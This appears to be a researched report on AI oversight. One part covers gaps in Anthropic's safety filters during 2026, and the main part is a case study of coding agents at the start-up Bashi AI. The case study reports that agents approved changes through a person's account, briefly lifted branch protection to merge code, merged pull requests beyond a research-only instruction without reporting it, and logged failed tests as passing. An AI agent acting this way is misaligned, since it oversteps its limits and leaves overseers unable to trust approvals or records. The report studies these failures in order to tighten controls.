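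The review is good evidence about ordinary contractors, assuming Sonnet 5 caught most of the dangerous conversations. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers, who can explain dangerous questions as part of their job. Anthropic thought a malicious person could have taken a red-teaming job. If ten of the 378 transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 would miss all ten about 43% of the time.

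In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as very low. After the discovery, it revised its rating for that period to low. It hadn't found an attack, but the February assessment had left out the feedback platforms.

Much of the press coverage concerned a change to a different rating, which had nothing to do with the contractors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

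Anthropic worries mainly that the missing filters make "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect huge numbers of conversations. He still considers a low rating reasonable for now. ai.rud.is argues that an eleven-month gap that also disabled its own logging isn't minor, whatever the outcome.

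Outside reviewers have examined other parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review, though it redacted nothing. The review doesn't cover the chapter on biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the whole report but hadn't done so when the report came out.

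An auditor could start with the 348 red-teaming transcripts outside the random sample. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in 58 hours.

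## Agents approving through a person's account at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (2026) is a study by Adam Manji, technical lead at the London start-up Bashi AI, of twelve weeks of his own team's work. It reports that every change that entered the main version of the company's code in early October 2026 had an approval on record, but that an AI agent had submitted many of those approvals through Manji's account.

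### A company preparing for an audit

Bashi AI is building software for credit funds. The software reads a borrower's confidential financial documents, extracts the figures and drafts a memo. An analyst makes the lending decision. Prospective clients wanted to know how Bashi AI protects those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit of its controls.

According to Manji, under CC8.1, the SOC 2 criterion for changes to systems, a company is expected to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but doesn't need two people to review each one. Bashi AI chose a two-person rule anyway. A change could enter the main branch, the shared copy of the code, only through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before merging it. Someone other than the author had to approve the pull request, and it had to pass an automated test. The company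 applied the same rule to releases into production.

The engineering team consisted of Manji, who led it, and two engineers, who wrote code and reviewed pull requests. All three worked with coding agents, and Manji often ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One session coordinated the work and merged finished changes, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. The company kept its code on GitHub, where no agent had its own account. Each session used the login of the person running it.

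### Checking every merge again

Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. For each one, he used GitHub's records to check whether two things had happened before the merge:

1. An account other than the author's had approved the final version, and that approval was still valid.
2. The required test had run on the same version and passed.

The timing matters because a test that passes after the merge can't have influenced the decision to merge.

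GitHub enforces both conditions when branch protection is on. Checking them again is still worthwhile because it finds merges made while protection was off or on branches where it never applied. The check takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so even a small company could run it every night.

To find out whether a person or an agent had acted, Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for approval and merge commands. He matched each command to the event GitHub recorded soon afterwards. He then checked 30 matches by hand and found one error, a merge that a different agent command had performed. A match shows that an agent issued the command, but not who decided that it should.

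Claude Code deletes session files after about 30 days, so this evidence starts on 14 September. It also comes only from Manji's machine, so it can't show what the engineers' agents did. Manji is both the study's author and its main subject. He manages the two engineers he surveyed, and he used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. He can't release the session files because of client confidentiality. But his main findings reflect badly on his own practice, which makes them easier to believe than favourable ones would be. The study covers one company, so its percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

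### From 26% to 100%

The results fall into three periods. They leave out 63 pull requests from a program that updates the outside software the company relies on.

| Period in 2026 | State of branch protection | Merges that met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | Administrators could merge without an approval | 103 of 391 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | The rule covered everyone, but agents suspended it around some merges | 41 of 59 (69%) |
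| 3 to 16 October | Protection stayed on | 263 of 263 into the main branch |

In the first period, the required test had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 merges had no earlier approval from anyone except the author, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier version. Unlike a test, an approval interrupts a colleague's work. These merges didn't break the company's rule, because the team only began working under it on 28 September.

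The October result is perfect, and it is accurate for what it measures. Branch protection worked as the team had configured it.

### The 71 approvals

Of the 263 merges in October, 192 had an engineer's approval, and 185 of those were for pull requests that Manji's agents had opened. The remaining 71 merges (27%) were of the engineers' own pull requests. For each of these, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and one of his agent sessions had submitted it.

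On 57 of the 71, the code also carried markers of an agent's work, so one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague reviewing another's code.

Agents submitted these approvals by design. A session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved it through Manji's account. Sometimes the session was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes he had told it to look for faults and make the decision. He didn't record which approvals he had decided himself, so the 71 approvals don't prove that a human decision was missing in every case. He may have read some of the changes carefully, but nobody, including him, can now tell which.

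A random sample of 25 of the 263 merges would include six or seven of the 71 on average, and nothing on GitHub would distinguish them from the rest. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to read them as approvals by the technical lead, and plans to disclose the practice in the company's description of its system. He should disclose it, because an auditor is unlikely to discover it otherwise. No auditor had assessed the evidence when he wrote the study.

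The table draws on his suggestions for what a company should record beyond what GitHub keeps.

| Auditor's question | What GitHub shows | What the company should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account and the time | Whether a person decided, and which agent session submitted the approval |
| Did the tests pass first? | The result for each version | What the test covered at that time |
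| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Every past change to the settings, with who made it and why |
| Who merged it? | The account and the time | The agent or script that did it, and on whose instruction |

### One account with too many powers

Manji's account could approve a pull request, merge it and change the branch protection rules. It therefore combined the approver and operator roles, one of the highest-priority pairs to separate, and could also edit the rule that separates them. This is another case of the role-administrator problem. The account was also the most frequent requester, having opened 487 of the 723 pull requests the team merged during the study, not counting those from the program that updates outside software. Manji's agents inherited all of the account's permissions, much as Kiro inherited its engineer's permissions at Amazon.

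Agent sessions also made every change to the branch protection settings that Manji found in the files. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted the rule, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and then restored the rule. On 29 September, a script removed the approval requirement for ten seconds, long enough to merge one pull request. During urgent security work from 30 September, scripts turned enforcement off before individual merges and back on straight afterwards.

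Anyone who checked the settings before or after one of these merges would have found protection switched on. Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from session files and a change log that agents had helped write. NIST's advice to keep audit records away from the people being audited applies equally to agents.

Written instructions didn't reliably restrain the agents either. In August, an agent that was only supposed to research and report back merged two of the team's pull requests and replaced another with a new one. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Between 21 September and 8 October, the company wrote 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. Technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of them and partially enforced seven, while the other 35 were just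 text. Manji classified the corrections with a model's help and nobody repeated the classification, so the line between full and partial enforcement may be imprecise.

xAI's employees could also ignore a written rule, but an agent that runs many times a day has far more occasions to do so. It also can't follow a correction unless someone gives it the file.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Bashi AI protected only its main and production branches. Its agents often divided a large change into a stack, in which each pull request builds on the one below it. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight pull requests in one stack within about ten minutes. An agent then took 58 seconds to merge seven of them, each into the branch below it.

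Each merge changed the next pull request in line, so six of the approvals no longer matched the version the agent merged. Tests on the new versions hadn't started. Nothing blocked these merges because the working branches were unprotected.

The company's rule allowed this, and branch protection worked once the combined change reached the main branch. GitHub cancelled the earlier approval, the engineer approved the combined version 34 minutes after the agent had finished, and the required test passed before the merge. The combined change covered 1,325 lines in 56 files. The engineer had approved the parts less than an hour earlier, so they had little incentive to reread them all, and there is no record of whether they did.

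Gating only the combined change is reasonable if the last reviewer looks at all of it. If a company also wants approvals on intermediate branches to count as evidence, it has to protect those branches too.

### What an approval asserts

Manji asked the two engineers what their approvals meant. On a five-point scale, one gave a 3 and the other a 4 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line. The engineer who answered 3 has agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to post the review. That engineer's approval therefore means that they have checked the agents' findings and accept the change, not that they have read the code.

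An approval that Manji left to a session means less, perhaps only that the tests passed and an agent found nothing serious. GitHub records all these approvals the same way. A company should write down what its approvals mean, so that an auditor doesn't assume they mean more than they do.

Reviewers can also attach conditions to an approval, but GitHub doesn't enforce them. Just after the period of the study, the first engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure which would otherwise have passed as valid. Manji's account merged both without the fix, and the engineer later proposed the fix separately for one of them. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead, which withholds the approval until the author has dealt with the condition.

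The engineers also weren't sure whose work they were reviewing. When asked whether they knew if a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request, they answered 2 and 3 out of 5.

### When review finds something

Both engineers considered review useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, and much less useful when they only read the changed lines. One ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automatic run. If that test fails 60% of the time, a single automatic run will miss the problem 40% of the time, while three runs will all miss it about 6% of the time. The other engineer found problems by trying values at the edge of the permitted range.

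Two engineers' answers to their manager can't establish how well review works, but older research is consistent with what they said. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which only 14% concerned defects and 29% suggested improvements to the code. It also cites research on three open-source projects, where components whose changes received little review discussion had more defects after release. Those components may have had other problems, so this doesn't prove that discussion prevented defects, but it is a reason to distrust approvals without comments.

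Someone who checks only an agent's findings will also miss whatever the agent missed. A different model might catch some of it. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) reports that a second model reviewed 51 changes Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. This is one developer's count from their own logs, so it isn't a general error rate. But it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on the same model to both write and approve a change.

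The volume of code makes careful reading harder. Anthropic went from merging about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewing September's changes for ten minutes each would take more than 5,000 hours a day.

The Claude Code team, which keeps its code in separate repositories, rations human attention. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), software rates each change's risk and requires approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

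That is encouraging evidence about ordinary mistakes, though the team improved several other checks over the same period. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because a team reverses a change when someone notices that it is broken, and a dishonest insider would try to write one that works. A change that involves only its author has no separation of duties between people.

### Emergency changes

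Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into Bashi AI's main or production branch broke the company's rule. One took place under a one-off suspension on 29 September, and the other 16 under an emergency change that the team had recorded for its security repairs. Someone approved 13 of the 17 afterwards, but nobody approved the other four.

CC8.1 provides for emergency changes. Manji points out that an auditor would treat a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval. The 13 late approvals are therefore worth having, although they came after the changes were in place.

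The emergency procedure also removed more protection than necessary. With enforcement off, neither the approval nor the test was compulsory, and the agents' merge script became the only check. On 1 October, the script misread the test results and recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the changes may have been harmless, but the log was still wrong and an auditor might have relied on it.

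A better procedure would suspend only the approval requirement and keep the automatic test compulsory, since an urgent repair can usually wait for a test even when it can't wait for a colleague to wake up. A named person, not an agent, would declare the emergency and set a time for it to end. The team could then block its next ordinary release until someone had reviewed everything merged during the emergency. That would have made the team decide what to do about the four merges that nobody went back to.

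### Giving agents their own accounts

Manji's main remedy is to give each agent role its own identity, so that agents would no longer use people's accounts. Agents could still propose and merge changes, but only people's approvals would count, and only people could alter branch protection.

Even with separate accounts, one agent could approve another's work, because GitHub's permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. To prevent this, Manji suggests requiring approval from a code owner (a reviewer responsible for particular files) and listing only people as code owners. Agents could still comment and review, but their approvals wouldn't meet the requirement.

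The person's approval also has to come through a channel that no agent can use. If Manji's login stays on the machine where his agents run, a session could go on approving changes as him. An agent's note that he agreed doesn't help either, because the agent could write it even if he hadn't. One solution would be for Manji to approve changes from a separate device that runs no agents, and to keep the approval credentials only there.

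Manji also recommends requiring approval of the most recent version by someone other than the person who uploaded it. For some of the 71 merges, his account had made the last upload, a routine update from the main branch. He hasn't tested whether GitHub would count such an update as an upload and reject the approval.

Only one of the eight items on his checklist was in place during the study. The merge script now reads the required test's own result instead of a summary, which fixes the fault of 1 October. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still working through his account. He planned to introduce separate identities and several other changes before the audit, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work or how much they slow the team.

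### SLSA's two trusted persons

One security standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), already requires people to make these decisions. It sets requirements for protecting software against tampering. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a part on writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025).

SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels, the highest of which requires two or more trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch before it is made. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent can't be one of the two.

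This creates extra review work for companies that give agents their own identities. When an agent uploads code through an engineer's account, the upload appears to come from a trusted person, so the team needs only one reviewer. If the agent uploads the same code under its own name, the uploader is not a person, and on a plain reading the team needs two human reviewers. A company could be tempted to keep the shared login to avoid the extra work, but it would meet the standard only on paper unless the engineer had actually examined and agreed to the change.

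SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates third-party software, as long as no one person can influence the robot's identity or code alone. A coding agent that takes its instructions from one engineer would be hard to fit into that category.

The standard also has strict rules on two problems that Bashi AI had. Reviewers must approve the final version of a change, including anything the author added during the review. And a company can claim a control only from the point when it began applying it without a break. If someone merges a change into the branch while the control is off, even for ten seconds, the period of continuous enforcement starts again. Bashi AI could claim continuous enforcement on its main branch from 3 October at the earliest, and it would still have to explain the 71 approvals.

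### What the coding platforms allow

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, opens pull requests under its own identity. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when someone asks Copilot for a pull request, their own approval won't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. This treats the agent's code as the requester's own, which makes sense because the requester decided what the agent should build. The rule wouldn't have helped Bashi AI, where Claude Code worked under people's logins and GitHub couldn't tell that an agent was involved.

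GitHub has since relaxed its position on agents as reviewers. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* describes Copilot as an advisory reviewer that cannot approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's approval could count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. A new upload cancels Copilot's approval, as it does a human reviewer's.

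A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A company that turns on both features should test whether Copilot can supply the required approval for code that Copilot wrote.

Anthropic moved in the same direction. In March 2026, it said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its review agents wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". In November, it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Claude Ship includes a feature that lets Claude approve some pull requests.

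Under Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a company writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve. The author can count as one of those people, so the author alone may satisfy a policy that requires one person. If the policy requires no people, a bot's pull request can merge before any person has seen it. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the policy requires a review first. Anthropic lists these cases in its instructions and advises companies to check for them.

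The policy file is therefore as sensitive as the branch protection settings, and nobody should be able to change it alone.

Farrag and Saber compared the published documentation of four coding agents. They found that two required a person to act at the merge stage and one only advised it. The fourth, Cursor, described an agent that can approve changes below a risk level the customer sets. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, so a user could be answerable for a change that only the product had evaluated.

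They also found that GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether the review was an approval. An auditor has to look at the pull request for that, and it won't show whether the approver understood the change.

### A rule that three people can keep

Standard advice on separating duties tends to assume a larger company. GitLab, another code-hosting site, publishes a design in which the people who deploy software can't edit it. The design requires GitLab's most expensive licence and separate groups of users for development and deployment. With three engineers, one of those groups would have only one member.

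Bashi AI's rule used dynamic separation, which suits a small team better, but following it still took time. The team made 263 merges into the main branch in ten working days, and a pull request that Manji presents as typical changed 922 lines. If a careful review took half an hour, the 71 approvals would have taken about 36 hours. Reviewing all 263 merges would have taken more than 130 hours, or over four hours per working day for each of the three people.

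The company could have people review fewer changes but review them properly. It could require a second person for any change that affects client documents, passwords, deployment or the protection settings, and let an agent review the rest under its own name. CC8.1 doesn't require two people for every change, so an auditor could assess this rule on its merits. The company would have to tell clients that no second person checks its routine code, which some of them may dislike.

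Someone on the team still has to be able to change branch protection. The safest arrangement is a separate administrator account that no agent can use, with an automatic message to all three people whenever anyone changes a setting. With that message, the two engineers would have learned about the ten-second suspension on the day it happened.
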